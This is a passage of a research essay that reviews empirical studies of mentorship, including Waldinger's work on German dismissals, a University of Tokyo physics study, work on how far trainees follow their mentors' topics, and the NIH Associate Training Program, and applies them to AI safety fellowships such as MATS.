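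In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) used the dismissals to study 690 people who took doctorates in mathematics in Germany between 1923 and 1938. The government dismissed professors for their ancestry or politics, so the quality of the faculty changed for reasons unconnected with the students' talent. Waldinger measured a department's quality by the average citations its professors had earned for papers published from 1925 to 1932. He then compared the change in students' outcomes between departments where the dismissals altered that average and departments where they didn't. This removes the effects of any fixed advantage a department such as Göttingen had, and of anything that affected all German students in a given year.

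Average faculty quality rose rather than fell at Kiel and Cologne, because the professors who had to leave were less cited than those who stayed. These cases help separate the effect of faculty quality from the general disruption of losing colleagues.

An increase of one standard deviation in faculty quality raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points (the average was 24%). It also raised the chance of becoming a full professor by 10 points (the average was 19%) and added 6.3 lifetime citations (the average was about 11). Waldinger could follow these students through their whole careers, which isn't possible with recent graduates.

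Some selection may remain, because German students often changed university and the best may have avoided Göttingen once its leading mathematicians had gone. Waldinger found the same results after excluding Jewish students, whose careers the regime was destroying, but this does not rule out selection among the other students.

The more important limitation is that Waldinger measured the whole faculty, not the student's own mentor. By 1934, a student at Göttingen had lost lecturers, seminars and famous recommenders, even if their supervisor had stayed. The nearest equivalent for a fellowship would be replacing many of the mentors and researchers in the building, not moving one fellow to a different stream.

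Established researchers seem to depend much less on the people around them. Waldinger's companion study of the same dismissals, *Peer Effects in Science*, found that the quality of local colleagues had no effect on professors' productivity, although the quality of their co-authors did. He suggests that doctoral students need good local faculty because they don't yet have a network elsewhere. Many fellows entering AI safety also lack such a network.

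### Physics students who lost a mentor

*Evaluating Professor Value-added* (Kikuchi and Nakajima, 2017) looks more closely at individual mentors, using data on 1,484 physics students and 119 mentors at the University of Tokyo, in cohorts from 1970 to 2004. Students there take a two-year master's degree and then a doctorate, normally in the same laboratory. When a professor retires, moves or dies, the students usually stay and work under someone else, often the laboratory's second-in-command. The study excludes students who changed mentor by choice.

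They look for extra variability in students' progress, not an average gain or loss. They first compare each student's progress during the doctorate with the same student's progress during the master's, which cancels out any talent that helps equally at both stages. They then compare the result across successive groups of students who started under the same professor. If the professor stayed throughout, both groups had the same mentor and should differ only by chance. If the professor left partway through the later group's training, the difference also reflects how the new mentor compares with the old one. Some replacements will be better and some worse, so if mentors matter, the differences should be more spread out where a professor left.

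The extra spread gives a minimum for the variance of mentor quality. If σ² is that variance and ρ is the correlation between the old and new mentors' quality, a departure adds 2σ²(1 − ρ) to the expected squared difference. Because ρ can't be lower than −1, the added amount is at most 4σ², so σ² is at least a quarter of the added amount.

On the most conservative of the main estimates, having a mentor who was one standard deviation better raised a doctoral student's research output by at least 0.54 standard deviations. The gain in first-author papers in top journals was 0.64, compared with an average of 0.39 per student. Comparable estimates of university teachers' effects on undergraduates' grades are around 0.05 standard deviations.

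The results could reflect mentors writing their students' papers. When Kikuchi and Nakajima gave students no credit for papers written with the mentor, the estimates shrank but remained statistically significant at the 10% level. The results also held when they used only moves and deaths, which a student could hardly have foreseen when choosing a laboratory. Other professors in the same subfield had at most about a third of the mentor's influence, and perhaps none.

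Disruption is harder to rule out, because losing a mentor might wreck one student's experiment and leave another's untouched. Students' outcomes would then vary more even if all mentors were equally good. Kikuchi and Nakajima found no significant average effect of departures, which is evidence against general harm, but some students may still have been harmed more than others. The evidence also comes from few people, since only about 8% of students changed mentor because a professor left. The study counts publications only up to about four years after the doctorate, and many of these were begun under the mentor, so it can't show whether the advantage lasts.

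### Star economists who change universities

*Dissertation Paths* (Angrist and Diederichs, 2024) studied doctoral graduates of eight elite American universities, with a main sample of 5,676 people who finished between 1994 and 2017. It counted the articles each graduate published in 137 highly cited journals in the six years after graduating. The average was 1.56, but only about half the graduates published any.

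At the level of individual students, successful mentors looked very valuable. Students with at least one mentor in the top 10% for recent publications published 0.70 more articles than those without one. Students also did better if their mentors' earlier students had done well. Students who cited a mentor's work in their thesis, a sign of a shared field, published 0.23 more articles. Writing papers with a mentor made no difference.

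Angrist and Diederichs then asked whether a university's graduates do better on average when it has more successful mentors. In the worked example, suppose the star and the ordinary mentor are in one department with ten trainees each. Seven of the 20 trainees are strong, and the department can expect 4.1 successes. If the star leaves and another ordinary mentor takes over the same trainees, the expected number is still 4.1, because the star only attracted the strong trainees and never helped them. The comparison is informative because a mentor who did help trainees would raise the department's average.

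Most of the apparent benefits became much weaker or too uncertain to interpret. Only the mentors' own research output still had a statistically significant effect, of about 0.16 articles per graduate for each additional article by the average mentor over five years. The estimate for past students' success was positive but imprecise, and the one for shared field was too imprecise to be informative. When mentors with exceptionally successful former students moved between universities, graduates of the university that gained them showed little sign of improvement. But influential mentors' moves did change what students read, since theses cited the mentor less at the old university and more at the new one.

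This is a good reason to distrust the individual-level results, but weak evidence that mentors do nothing. Suppose a star adds 0.70 articles to the record of each of three students in a cohort of 25. The cohort's average rises by only 0.08, which would be hard to detect. The university-level comparison also removes only the sorting of students within a university. If a star's arrival attracts stronger applicants, the average will rise even if the star's mentoring has no effect, which could explain some of the remaining effect.

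The two large correlational studies reached different conclusions about whether mentors can take on too many people. Ma and colleagues found that trainees did worse when their mentor had more students. Angrist and Diederichs found that larger cohorts published about as much per person as smaller ones. They suspect that elite economics departments have spare mentoring capacity. AI safety programmes that need hundreds of mentors probably don't have that spare capacity.

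### When a co-author is not a mentor

All this assumes that researchers know who mentored whom. Thesis records usually show this, but informal mentoring leaves no such record, and researchers may be tempted to infer it from joint papers.

In November 2020, *Nature Communications* published a paper on informal mentorship whose abstract linked a higher proportion of female mentors to lower later impact for the women they mentored. Retraction Watch's *nature communications looking into paper on mentorship after strong negative reaction* (2020) reports that the journal opened a priority investigation within days. An earlier version, *The Impact of Informal Mentorship in Academic Collaborations* (2019), gives the basic definition of a mentor as a senior scientist who published with a junior one in the same discipline and with the same US affiliation. This definition produced 2.5 million pairs.

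The European Molecular Biology Laboratory objected in its *Statement on recent paper on mentorships in academia* that co-authors from different laboratories typically discuss only the project, not anyone's career. Three independent experts agreed that co-authorship could not be used as a measure of mentorship, and added that nobody had validated the measure of mentorship quality, which was based on the senior scientists' citations and connections. AlShebli, Makovi and Rahwan withdrew the paper about five weeks after publication, but wrote in *Retraction Note* (2020) that they still believe their findings about co-authorship.

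Such findings can arise without any mentoring. A junior scientist with highly cited co-authors may work in a popular field or a well-funded laboratory, and either could raise their citations for years. If readers cite women's papers less than equally good papers by men, teams with more women will also appear to do worse, regardless of the mentoring within them.

The same mistake would be easy to make in AI safety, where a fellowship paper may list the mentor, a research manager and several collaborators. Counting every senior coauthor as a mentor would include some people who gave no guidance, and would miss a mentor who spent a summer talking a fellow out of bad projects but never coauthored a paper.

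### How large an effect is credible

Mentors very probably affect trainees' later success. Studies of the dismissals in Germany and the departures in Tokyo, which changed who was teaching for reasons largely outside the students' control, both found substantial effects. The economics results suggest that ordinary comparisons between different mentors' trainees can greatly exaggerate these effects.

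Spending a whole doctorate with a clearly better mentor could credibly raise a researcher's later publications or citations by roughly 10% to 50%. This range is a judgement, not a pooled estimate, because the studies measure different things. The lower figure is close to the economics estimate of 0.16 articles on an average of 1.56. The upper figure is slightly below Waldinger's estimate of 6.3 citations on an average of 11, which reflects a better faculty as a whole. The Tokyo estimate is larger still, but it covers papers written during or soon after the training. The fivefold difference in prizes is not a credible estimate of a mentor's effect, and even the twofold difference that remains after adjustment could mostly reflect selection.

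Mentors have far less time with fellows than with doctoral students, so these figures don't directly apply to fellowships. Research on physicians who trained at the US National Institutes of Health is a closer comparison for shorter programmes.

The figures don't isolate research taste either. A better mentor may also have better equipment, more money, more influential friends and a reputation that gets a trainee's papers read. The outcomes are publications, citations, professorships and prizes, which all depend partly on what other researchers already admire. A mentor could therefore raise trainees' citations by steering them towards fashionable topics, without improving their judgement. Teaching a fellow to abandon a popular agenda that won't make AI systems safer could help the field but lower the fellow's citations.

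## How far trainees follow their mentors' topics

Trainees face conflicting pressures over topic divergence, which is how much their research topics differ from their mentor's. Hiring committees and funders want young scientists to show independence, but a trainee who leaves the mentor's subject loses much of the help the mentor could give.

Xing, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The independence paradox in scientific careers*, examined this trade-off over whole careers. They combined the Academic Family Tree, a website where volunteers record who trained whom, with publication records in chemistry, neuroscience and physics from 1960 to 2021. The combined data covered about 500,000 pairs of mentors and trainees, some 80,000 scientists and nearly 10 million papers.

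### Sorting papers into topics

For each pair, Xing and colleagues built a co-citation network of the two people's papers, linking two papers if at least one later paper cites both. They assumed that papers cited together are probably about related things.

An algorithm then divides the map into groups, with many lines inside the groups and few between them. A division's score is the share of lines that fall inside groups minus the share expected by chance, given how many lines each paper has. The algorithm searches for the division with the highest score. Every group with at least ten papers counts as a topic.

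Suppose a mentor has written 100 papers on four topics, with 40 on the first, 30 on the second, 20 on the third and 10 on the fourth. The median share is 25%. The two topics above the median are the mentor's primary topics, and the other two are secondary. A topic is new if the trainee has published on it but the mentor has not.

R is the share of a trainee's topics that are not among the mentor's topics. If the trainee publishes on two of the mentor's topics and two new ones, R is 2/4, or 1/2. R ranges from 0, when the trainee publishes only on the mentor's topics, to 1, when the two have no topic in common. R does not depend on how many papers the trainee wrote on each topic, or on whether the shared topics were primary or secondary.

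The other measure, average network distance, comes straight from the map. The distance between two papers is the smallest number of lines that connects them. If nothing connects them, they get the longest distance found anywhere on the map. The average distance L covers every pairing of one of the trainee's papers with one of the mentor's:

L = (sum of all the distances) / (trainee's papers × mentor's papers)

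With two papers each and distances of 1, 2, 2 and 3, L is 8/4 = 2.

R and L can differ for the same trainee. A trainee who spends a whole career on one of the mentor's six topics has an R of 0, but may have a high L because most of the mentor's papers are on other topics.

### What the most successful trainees worked on

Xing and colleagues compared trainees in general with the most-cited 20%. They counted only citations within five years of each paper's publication, so that older papers had no advantage. Everyone in the comparison had published their first paper before 1990, which left time for a career of more than 30 years.

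Most elite trainees worked on some of their mentor's topics and some new ones. Trainees in general were more likely than elite ones to stay entirely within their mentor's topics. Few in either group shared no topics with their mentor, and this was slightly rarer among the elite. The pattern was the same in all three sciences.

Some of this may be an artifact of how topics are counted. Because the mentor has no papers on a new topic, the trainee must have written at least ten for it to count. People with many citations usually have many papers, so more of their side interests reach that threshold. Xing and colleagues found similar patterns after controlling for the breadth of each pair's map, which should remove part of the problem.

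Some elite trainees overtook their mentors in total impact. Early in their careers, these trainees gained citations quickly on the mentor's secondary topics. They later gained more from new topics than from the mentor's primary ones, and they reached that point sooner than other trainees.

The map doesn't show who brought a topic into the laboratory, so it doesn't by itself support advising trainees to start at the edge of their mentor's work. A trainee who opens a line of research and lists the mentor as a coauthor on two of the papers will seem to be working on one of the mentor's secondary topics, even though the mentor followed the trainee.

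Trainees can also more easily exceed a mentor's impact on a topic where the mentor has published little. In chemistry, about 37% of trainees had more impact than their mentor on secondary topics only, and 1% on primary topics only. Mentors by definition have more papers on primary topics, so a large gap between these percentages would be likely even if trainees did equally good work on both.

The relationship between distance and impact was an inverted U in all three sciences: trainees at moderate distances from their mentor had the most impact. To test this, Xing and colleagues fitted a regression that includes both the distance and its square:

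impact = a + bL − cL² + other factors

If b and c are both positive, predicted impact rises with distance L until L = b/(2c) and then falls. The other factors include the trainee's career length and number of papers, and the mentor's citations.

There was a reason to distrust this curve, because citations affect the measures of both distance and success. A paper that few people cite has few links on the co-citation map, so it tends to be far from everything else. A trainee whose work was rarely cited would therefore look both distant and unsuccessful, which alone could produce the falling half of the curve. Xing and colleagues measured distance again using only the text of titles and abstracts, and found the same shape. This makes the curve much more credible, although the second measure still leaves out papers that are not on the co-citation map.

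The curve predicts an individual's career poorly. The regression's variables together explain about 20% of the variation in trainees' impact in chemistry and neuroscience and 16% in physics (R² of 0.20 and 0.16, unrelated to the share R), and distance accounts for only part of that. A trainee also can't aim for the peak, because nobody can calculate L until other people have cited the papers.

The rising half of the curve agrees with Ma and colleagues' finding that trainees did their best work after breaking from their mentor's topics. Selection could explain part of both results.

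### The trainees who left science

The regressions cover only trainees with careers of at least 30 years, so they exclude anyone who tried to become independent early and then left science. Suppose 100 trainees stay close to their mentor's topics, and 40 of them have long careers with 1,000 citations each. Another 100 move away, and 20 of them have long careers with 1,500 citations each. Moving away looks 50% better if we count only the long careers, but 25% worse if we average over everyone who started and count the rest as zero (300 citations against 400).

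Research on group size had a similar problem. Earlier studies found that people from large groups did better, but these studies had often followed only those who stayed in academia. Physics World's *Early-career researchers in large research groups are more likely to leave academia* describes a study of 309,654 scientists designed to correct this.

It is less clear whether moving away from a mentor's topics makes people more likely to leave academia. In *Research independence*, Patsali, Pezzoni and Visentin (2024) compared the abstracts of 42,630 French doctoral theses in science and engineering, including theses by people who later left academia, with those of papers their supervisors published around the same time. Students whose theses were less like their supervisor's work were more likely to start an academic career, so divergence doesn't seem to have made people leave, at least in France.

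The French students who diverged and stayed in academia published more papers but received fewer citations. Their supervisors also tended to have less influential research and smaller networks, which could explain part of the citation gap. Among students who stayed in academia, divergence was associated with better career outcomes in mathematics and physics, but with worse ones in engineering and in the group of fields covering medicine, biology and chemistry.

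In *Reproduction of Scientists*, Woo and Shibayama found that the effect also depends on how many trainees a mentor has and how fast the field is growing. They linked 78,102 people with American doctorates to 17,011 mentors. For each trainee, they compared the text of the dissertation with the titles of the mentor's papers from the year of the dissertation and the ten years before it. They left out papers that mentors wrote with their trainees, which would have made the two look more alike.

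Trainees who explored topics further from their mentor's published less on average, and the exploration had a lasting effect on their choice of topics. In large groups, trainees of the same mentor compete for the same jobs and leave research earlier, but less so if they explored. Exploration helped most in fast-growing fields. Trainees whose mentors had few trainees, and those in established fields, did better by staying close to their mentor's topics on every outcome that Woo and Shibayama considered.

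Conditions in AI safety resemble those in which exploration helped. The field is growing fast, and Nanda's fellows at MATS are already a large group. If many of them apply for interpretability jobs at the same few organisations, those who can also work on other topics should have an advantage.

### Evidence for staying close

The strongest evidence against advising trainees to move away from their mentors' topics comes from biomedicine. In *Advisor–Advisee Research Overlap and Its Implications for Scientists’ Early-Career Performance*, Ding, Liu and colleagues studied 11,289 new faculty members in the United States and the 5,632 mentors who had trained them between 1985 and 2009. Over their first ten years of running their own research, those whose agendas overlapped more with their mentor's were more likely to win a major grant from the National Institutes of Health, published more papers,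 and received more citations. Overlap was unrelated to how disruptive their early work was, so there was no sign that staying close made it more conventional.

This study also leaves out people who never became faculty, whether they stayed close to their mentors' topics or moved away from them.

The results are consistent with the inverted U if staying close to the mentor's topics helps early in a career and moving away helps later. In Xing and colleagues' data, trainees gained least from new topics in their first ten years, and gained more from them than from the mentor's primary topics only after about 20 years. The biomedical study would then have captured most of the disadvantage of moving away and little of the benefit. Or most of the biomedical faculty may have been past the peak of the inverted U, where moving closer to the mentor would help.

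A fellow who needs an endorsement in three months and a job within a year will gain little from a topic that takes 20 years to benefit their career. AI safety researchers who expect very capable AI within a few years may also see little point in a 20-year career strategy, even if it would eventually bring them more citations.

### Combining two mentors

A trainee's work may differ from one mentor's because it draws on another's. For example, a neuroscientist who joins an interpretability stream might apply a technique from their doctoral lab.

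Liénard and colleagues looked for this kind of combination in biomedicine. They studied 18,856 triplets of a trainee, a doctoral mentor and a postdoctoral mentor, covering 12,853 different trainees. They converted the vocabulary of each person's abstracts into a list of 400 numbers and compared the lists. They counted trainees as successful if they had gone on to train at least one student or postdoc, and 60% of the trainees had not.

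In direct comparisons, trainees who went on to train others had mentors whose work was less alike, but their own papers were more similar to each mentor's work. Liénard and colleagues call this intellectual synthesis and suggest that such trainees can link two research communities and take ideas from one to the other.

The statistical model supports a weaker claim. In its final version, which included only the 2,109 triplets with enough data, people were more likely to stay in academia if their two mentors differed and if their own work was close to the postdoctoral mentor's. The researchers dropped closeness to the doctoral mentor because it didn't improve the model's predictions. Someone who changed fields after the doctorate and took up the second mentor's topics, without combining them with the first's, would fit this result just as well. The number of people the mentors had trained also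 predicted success better than publication similarity did.

Having very different mentors may also be risky. Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020), in *A genealogical approach to academic success*, studied more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related parts of physics and chemistry. Doctoral students benefited from having several supervisors, but those whose supervisors came from different intellectual backgrounds were more likely to end up at either extreme, later training many students or none. The researchers think this is because combining unrelated expertise often fails but sometimes produces something really new.

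People who enter AI safety through several programmes can also combine their mentors' ideas. Counting the trainees they later supervise would be a poor measure of whether combining ideas helps them, because it would miss useful work by those who never supervise anyone.

### Why trainees stay close

A trainee may stay on a mentor's topic because they have learned to see why it matters, because it is the only topic they have the skills for, or because the people who could hire, fund or recommend them all work on it. Only the first reason involves research taste, but the trainee's papers might look the same in each case.

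One sign that a trainee has learned judgement is a willingness to drop a topic when the reasons for working on it no longer hold. Ines, the hypothetical fellow who kept training probes after her fellowship, couldn't say what result would make her stop, so judgement is probably not what kept her on the topic.

People can also take up the topics around them before they have any research judgement. In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019), Bell and colleagues linked patent records to tax records and found that children who grew up among inventors in a particular technology class were more likely to patent in that class as adults. Among people living in Boston, for example, those who grew up in Silicon Valley were especially likely to patent in computing, while those from Minneapolis, which has many medical device makers, were especially likely to patent in medical devices.

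These children can't have been weighing research agendas. They may have known about some careers and not others, or found it easier to imagine themselves in a job that a neighbour had. Girls were more likely to become inventors in a technology class if women nearby patented in it, but male inventors had no such effect on them. That would be surprising if the children had only been absorbing technical knowledge. Family contacts could still explain some of the results, and growing up near an inventor is very different from training under one. But the study shows that shared topics are weak evidence of shared judgement.

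Skills can keep researchers on a topic because those skills are worth less on other topics. Hill and colleagues measured this loss across millions of papers and patents in *The pivot penalty in research* (*Nature*, 2025). For papers, they judged how far researchers had moved by comparing the journals a new paper cited with those its authors had cited previously. The further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less impact the new paper had. Among papers from 2020, about 7% of those closest to the authors' previous work ranked in the top 5% by citations for their field and year, compared with about 2% of those furthest away.

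Researchers may change direction because their old work is going badly, so the penalty could partly reflect who chooses to move. Hill and colleagues therefore also looked at events that pushed or pulled people into new areas, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, and still found a penalty. An anonymous reviewer of an earlier version of the paper (Evaluator 1, 2025, *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"*) raised other possible explanations, including the timing of rewards and changes in journals' editorial preferences. The reviewer also questioned measuring how far people had moved by journal rather than by field.

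The pivot penalty depends on how far a researcher moves from their own earlier work, not from their mentor's. The two distances are nearly the same for a trainee whose only papers are on the mentor's topics. But a physicist who enters AI safety through a fellowship pivots by taking up the mentor's topic, so they could follow their mentor very closely and still face the full penalty.

Some of the penalty for changing subject appears before a person has much of a research career. In *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) analysed 171,347 applications to doctoral programmes at a large American university, 38.5% of them from people whose previous degree was in a different subject. After adjusting for grades, test scores and other differences, they found that an average-sized change of subject lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points,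 from a base of 15%. Students who had made such a change were also about 11% less likely to graduate at any given time than those who hadn't, but they published about as much and received about as many citations.

Applicants have little reputation to lose, so their lack of training in the new subject is a more likely cause, along with admissions committees' doubts about whether these applicants would fit in. The students' slower graduation suggests that the doubts have some basis. But the disadvantage of changing subject seems fairly small at this stage, and it doesn't show up in the students' research.

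In the same applications, the estimated penalty was 74% smaller for applicants who had a recommender in the new field. This difference was statistically significant on two measures of distance, but not on the main one. The recommender may reassure a committee that the applicant is committed to the new field, or may have taught the applicant something about it.

Xing and colleagues found that a mentor's network helps trainees more reliably than writing papers with the mentor does. Trainees who shared more collaborators with their mentor had more impact in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. In chemistry and neuroscience, trainees who kept writing with the mentor after the first five years had less impact. In physics, it was instead trainees who collaborated heavily with the mentor during the first five years who had less impact. Trainees who need the mentor's network can apparently keep it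 while working on a different topic.

Ding and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by comparing fields of different maturity and mentors of different status. They concluded that the benefit of overlap came mainly from tacit knowledge, not the mentor's reputation. This counts against the idea that trainees stay close to their mentors' topics mainly to borrow their standing. But the result doesn't separate skill from judgement, because tacit knowledge includes both knowing how to keep a difficult cell culture alive and knowing which experiment deserves the effort.

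AI agents may help show whether fellows stay on their mentors' topics because of their skills, or because of judgement or networks. If agents take over more of the coding and experiments, fellows should lose less of their useful skill by moving to a new topic. If they still stay, that would suggest judgement or networks are the reason.

### Primary and secondary topics in AI safety

Most AI safety mentors would not qualify for Xing and colleagues' study, which required at least 20 papers per scientist and at least ten per topic. SPAR typically accepts mentors with the experience of a late doctoral student, and few people at that stage have published 20 papers. A mentor whose papers all fell into one topic would also have no primary topic, because a primary topic's share must be higher than the median, and a single topic's share is the median.

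AI safety mentors still have main and side interests, but a side interest can become the main one within a few years. Nanda learned interpretability at Anthropic in 2021 under Chris Olah, who was then best known for studying image-recognition networks. Olah's team had recently turned to transformers, the type of network behind language models. Nanda co-authored the team's first major paper on them, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, published that December.

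By number of papers, transformers were at most a secondary topic for Olah in 2021, but they have since become his main subject. Whether Nanda started at the edge or the centre of his mentor's work therefore depends on the date of the count. That date matters less for a chemist who keeps the same main topic for 30 years.

The published record is also harder to use. Much of Olah's work appeared in the online journal *Distill* and on a website run by Anthropic's interpretability team, and other AI safety researchers publish important results as blog posts. Databases built around journals and conferences cover these sources unevenly, so a co-citation map could leave out some of the work a trainee learned most from.

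Comparing texts, as Patsali and colleagues did with theses, would suit fellowships better. Researchers could compare a fellow's later project summaries with what the mentor wrote in the two or three years before the fellowship. This would work for a fellow with only one paper, and the fixed period would exclude the mentor's later changes of topic. But Nanda's current work would probably score as similar to Olah's, because both write about the inner workings of language models. The method could easily miss Nanda's decision to stop trying to explain networks completely, which changed his agenda but not his topic.

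## What a short training programme can leave behind

A fellow spends a few months with a mentor and may then work for decades without them, so a fellowship matters mostly for what the fellow still does after leaving. Imprinting is the lasting effect of early, intense training on how a person works. A trainee who runs experiments the mentor's way in the mentor's laboratory may only be following local custom. If they still work that way elsewhere ten years later, the training has probably left an imprint.

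In *Career Imprints* (2005), Monica Higgins argued that an imprint is more likely to last when people later work alongside others who share it, are free to choose how they work, and believe it helped them succeed. Former AI safety fellows often meet the first condition, because many work at the same few organisations. At a company that sets its teams' priorities, they have less freedom to choose how they work than they would as independent researchers.

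The first condition also makes imprinting hard to detect. A researcher whose colleagues trained in the same place may keep the old habits because those colleagues expect it.

### Physicians at the National Institutes of Health

The closest historical parallel to an AI safety fellowship is the Associate Training Program of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). It began in 1953 with about 15 medical graduates, who usually spent two years doing research under senior investigators at the NIH campus in Bethesda, Maryland. Few had done much research before. The programme became far more popular during the Vietnam War, because the government was drafting doctors and a place at the NIH counted as military service. It peaked at 229 trainees in 1973 and failed to fill its places the following year, after the draft had effectively ended.

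Robert Lefkowitz, who later won a Nobel Prize in Chemistry, was one of these trainees. According to the National Academy of Medicine's *Sustaining the Biomedical Workforce* (2026), he arrived with no research experience and had intended only to practise medicine. His first year of research was difficult, and he published his first papers later.

Historians thought the records of rejected applicants were lost until an NIH archivist found boxes of their index cards in 2015. *Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2019) used the cards to study the 3,075 male physicians who reached the interview stage between 1965 and 1975, of whom 1,929 attended the programme and 1,146 did not. It followed them to 2017, when the youngest was 65.

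Those who attended published an average of 78 papers after their training, compared with 37 for those who didn't attend. But the NIH had favoured applicants with stronger records. Those it admitted had an average of 1.0 papers when they applied, compared with 0.6 for those it turned down. To adjust for this, Azoulay and colleagues estimated each applicant's probability of admission, *e*, from information such as their medical school, honours and earlier papers. They gave each person who attended a weight of 1/*e*, and each person who didn't a weight of 1/(1 − *e*).

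Suppose 100 applicants have a publication and 100 don't, and the programme admits 80 of those with one and 50 of those without. Applicants with a publication had a 20% chance of rejection, so each of the 20 rejected counts five times. They had an 80% chance of admission, so each of the 80 admitted counts 1.25 times. Both weighted totals are 100. Applicants without a publication had a 50% chance of either outcome, so each counts twice, which also gives 100 admitted and 100 rejected. After weighting, half of the admitted group and half of the rejected group have a publication, so earlier publications can't explain any difference between the two groups' later careers.

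In a 2021 revision of the study, Azoulay and colleagues estimated that the programme raised the number of papers by 64% on average across all applicants, and by 67% among those who attended. The first version's estimates were 68% and 60%. The programme also made people 15 to 17 percentage points more likely to start their careers in a research job; the difference was 21 points before weighting. The gap in research jobs was at least as large at the end of their careers.

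Some of the extra papers exist because more of the trainees became researchers, and doctors who only see patients seldom publish. When Azoulay and colleagues compared only people who had started in research jobs, the effects shrank, sometimes by half. That comparison is biased, because the programme influenced who took those jobs. The revision used a different adjustment for people's chances of leaving research, and the effects shrank much less. So it is unclear how much of the gain came from making doctors into researchers and how much from making researchers more productive.

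### How much the NIH could tell at an interview

The weights can only balance what was on the cards or in public records. The investigators also met the applicants, and may have noticed curiosity or persistence that the cards didn't record. The war doesn't solve this selection problem, because although it led many more doctors to apply, the NIH still chose among them. Azoulay and colleagues also tested the draft lottery as a natural experiment, but found that applicants whose numbers came up were no more likely to attend, because medical students had already deferred their service.

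The interviewers may not have been good at spotting future scientists. Harold Varmus, who later shared a Nobel Prize for work on cancer genes, thought his training in literature had mattered more at his interview than his interest in the laboratory's field. The investigator's wife was a poet who complained that her husband's colleagues seldom talked about books. Azoulay and colleagues also cite a Houston medical school that in 1979 had to admit 50 students it had rejected after interviews. These students did about as well as the rest.

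The estimated effect was also at least as large among the 1,837 applicants who had published nothing before applying, even though interviewers had little evidence of their research ability. By one standard calculation, unrecorded differences between the groups would have to matter about 1.7 times as much as the recorded ones to explain away all of the effect on publications. That would be a lot of hidden selection, though it is possible because the records contained little about motivation. The programme probably had a large effect, but perhaps smaller than 64%.

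### What changed in their research

A count of papers doesn't show whether trainees learned a way of choosing research problems. Many former NIH trainees said they had learned to move between patients and the laboratory, an approach now called translational research. Michael Brown and Joseph Goldstein, for example, saw patients there with an inherited form of very high cholesterol. Their later laboratory work traced the disease to missing receptors for a type of cholesterol particle and helped lead to statin drugs.

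Azoulay and colleagues classified papers by the subject keywords that the US National Library of Medicine assigns to them. In the first version of the study, a paper counted as translational if it had one keyword for a disease and another for a laboratory technique or a model organism, such as the fruit fly. They estimated that the programme increased the shares of trainees' papers that were laboratory research or clinical trials citing translational papers. The share of translational papers also rose, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change.

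The revision used a broader set of laboratory keywords and counted papers instead of shares. It covers the 2,584 people who published at least one paper after training that others later cited:

| Type of paper | Estimated increase from attending |
|---|---|
| All papers | 48% |
| Basic science | 120% |
| Translational | 54% |
| Clinical trials | 54% |
| Clinical trials that cite translational papers | 60% |
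| Other clinical papers | 12% (not statistically significant) |

The increase in translational papers is now statistically significant, but it is only slightly larger than the increase in all papers, so their share of the trainees' work hardly changed. Clinical trials that built on translational papers also increased only slightly more than clinical trials in general. The shift towards basic laboratory science is much clearer.

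Azoulay and colleagues describe the result as a distinct translational style. They argue that selection alone can't explain it because interviewers could hardly have judged a young doctor's aptitude for translational research. That seems right, but the largest change was in laboratory science, and interviewers could easily have asked applicants whether they liked working in a laboratory. Those who attended had also applied to more of the NIH's institutes, 3.9 on average against 2.9, which suggests they were keener on research from the start. The weights adjust for the number of institutes, but not for all the reasons someone applied to them.

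The change lasted, as imprinting requires. Only about 8% of attendees took their first permanent job as NIH staff scientists, so most of the later papers came from people who had moved elsewhere. Many went to medical schools, which more than doubled their faculties between 1975 and 2005 and employed many other former NIH trainees. These circumstances met Higgins's conditions for a lasting imprint unusually well, so it's hard to say how long the new habits would have lasted among colleagues who didn't share them.

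The trainees may have become better at choosing questions, as well as doing more laboratory science. The number of their papers among the most-cited 1% for their year increased by 96%, more than their total number of papers did. But the ranking compared each paper with biomedical papers of all kinds, so if laboratory papers tend to attract more citations than clinical ones, a move into the laboratory would produce some of this increase even if the trainees' judgement had not improved.

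### Two years or three

If the programme itself changed careers, people who stayed longer should have changed more. Two years were enough to meet the military obligation, and 1,321 trainees left at that point. Another 596 stayed for three years or more. The revised study compared both groups with applicants who never attended:

| Outcome | Two years | Three years or more |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in career papers | 49% | 106% |
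| Increase in citations | 42% | 153% |
| Increase in chance of a first job in research | 17 points | 26 points |

Azoulay and colleagues think this pattern counts against prestige as the main explanation. A doctor could put the NIH on a résumé after two years, and a third year would hardly impress employers more.

But trainees did not get a third year at random. Those who had found they loved research had a reason to stay, and those who wanted to see patients could leave. After two years, mentors also knew much better whom they wanted to keep. About 60 of those who stayed had moved on to another NIH fellowship. As Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge, a longer stay would therefore predict a better career even if trainees had learned nothing in the third year.

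The same problem would affect any comparison between MATS fellows who continue into the extension and those who don't, because admission to the extension is selective too.

Twelve NIH trainees left within a year, and their later careers looked like those of people who never attended. Twelve people are far too few to show that a short stay does nothing, and people who quit a programme early are unusual in other ways.

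### Habits that trainees didn't choose

Selection is easier to rule out when trainees pick up something they weren't looking for in a mentor. Pierre Azoulay had earlier used this idea with Christopher Liu and Toby Stuart in *Social Influence Given (Partially) Deliberate Matching* (2017), a study of whether young biomedical scientists learn to patent from their postdoctoral advisers.

New postdocs choose an adviser mainly for the science, and partly for practical reasons such as location. The adviser's attitude to commercial work usually has little to do with the choice, but the postdocs will see it every day for several years. So if postdocs whose advisers patent are more likely to patent later, their own prior interest is a less likely explanation than if they had chosen those advisers for their patenting.

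Azoulay, Liu and Stuart found this pattern after weighting the scientists by the factors that influenced their choice of adviser. The weak point is that scientists who choose an adviser for the science can also unintentionally select for patenting. A laboratory that designs drug candidates will produce more patentable results than one that studies fruit-fly behaviour, and a postdoc who stays in drug design will have more to patent. The study adjusted for how patentable the research was, but only as well as the records allowed.

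A fellow in AI safety typically chooses a stream for its agenda, but also learns what the mentor thinks about working at AI companies or publishing on a blog instead of in a journal. The fellow may adopt these views without having compared mentors on them. A later survey could look for this effect by asking former fellows about topics that were not in the stream's description.

### A two-day workshop for economists

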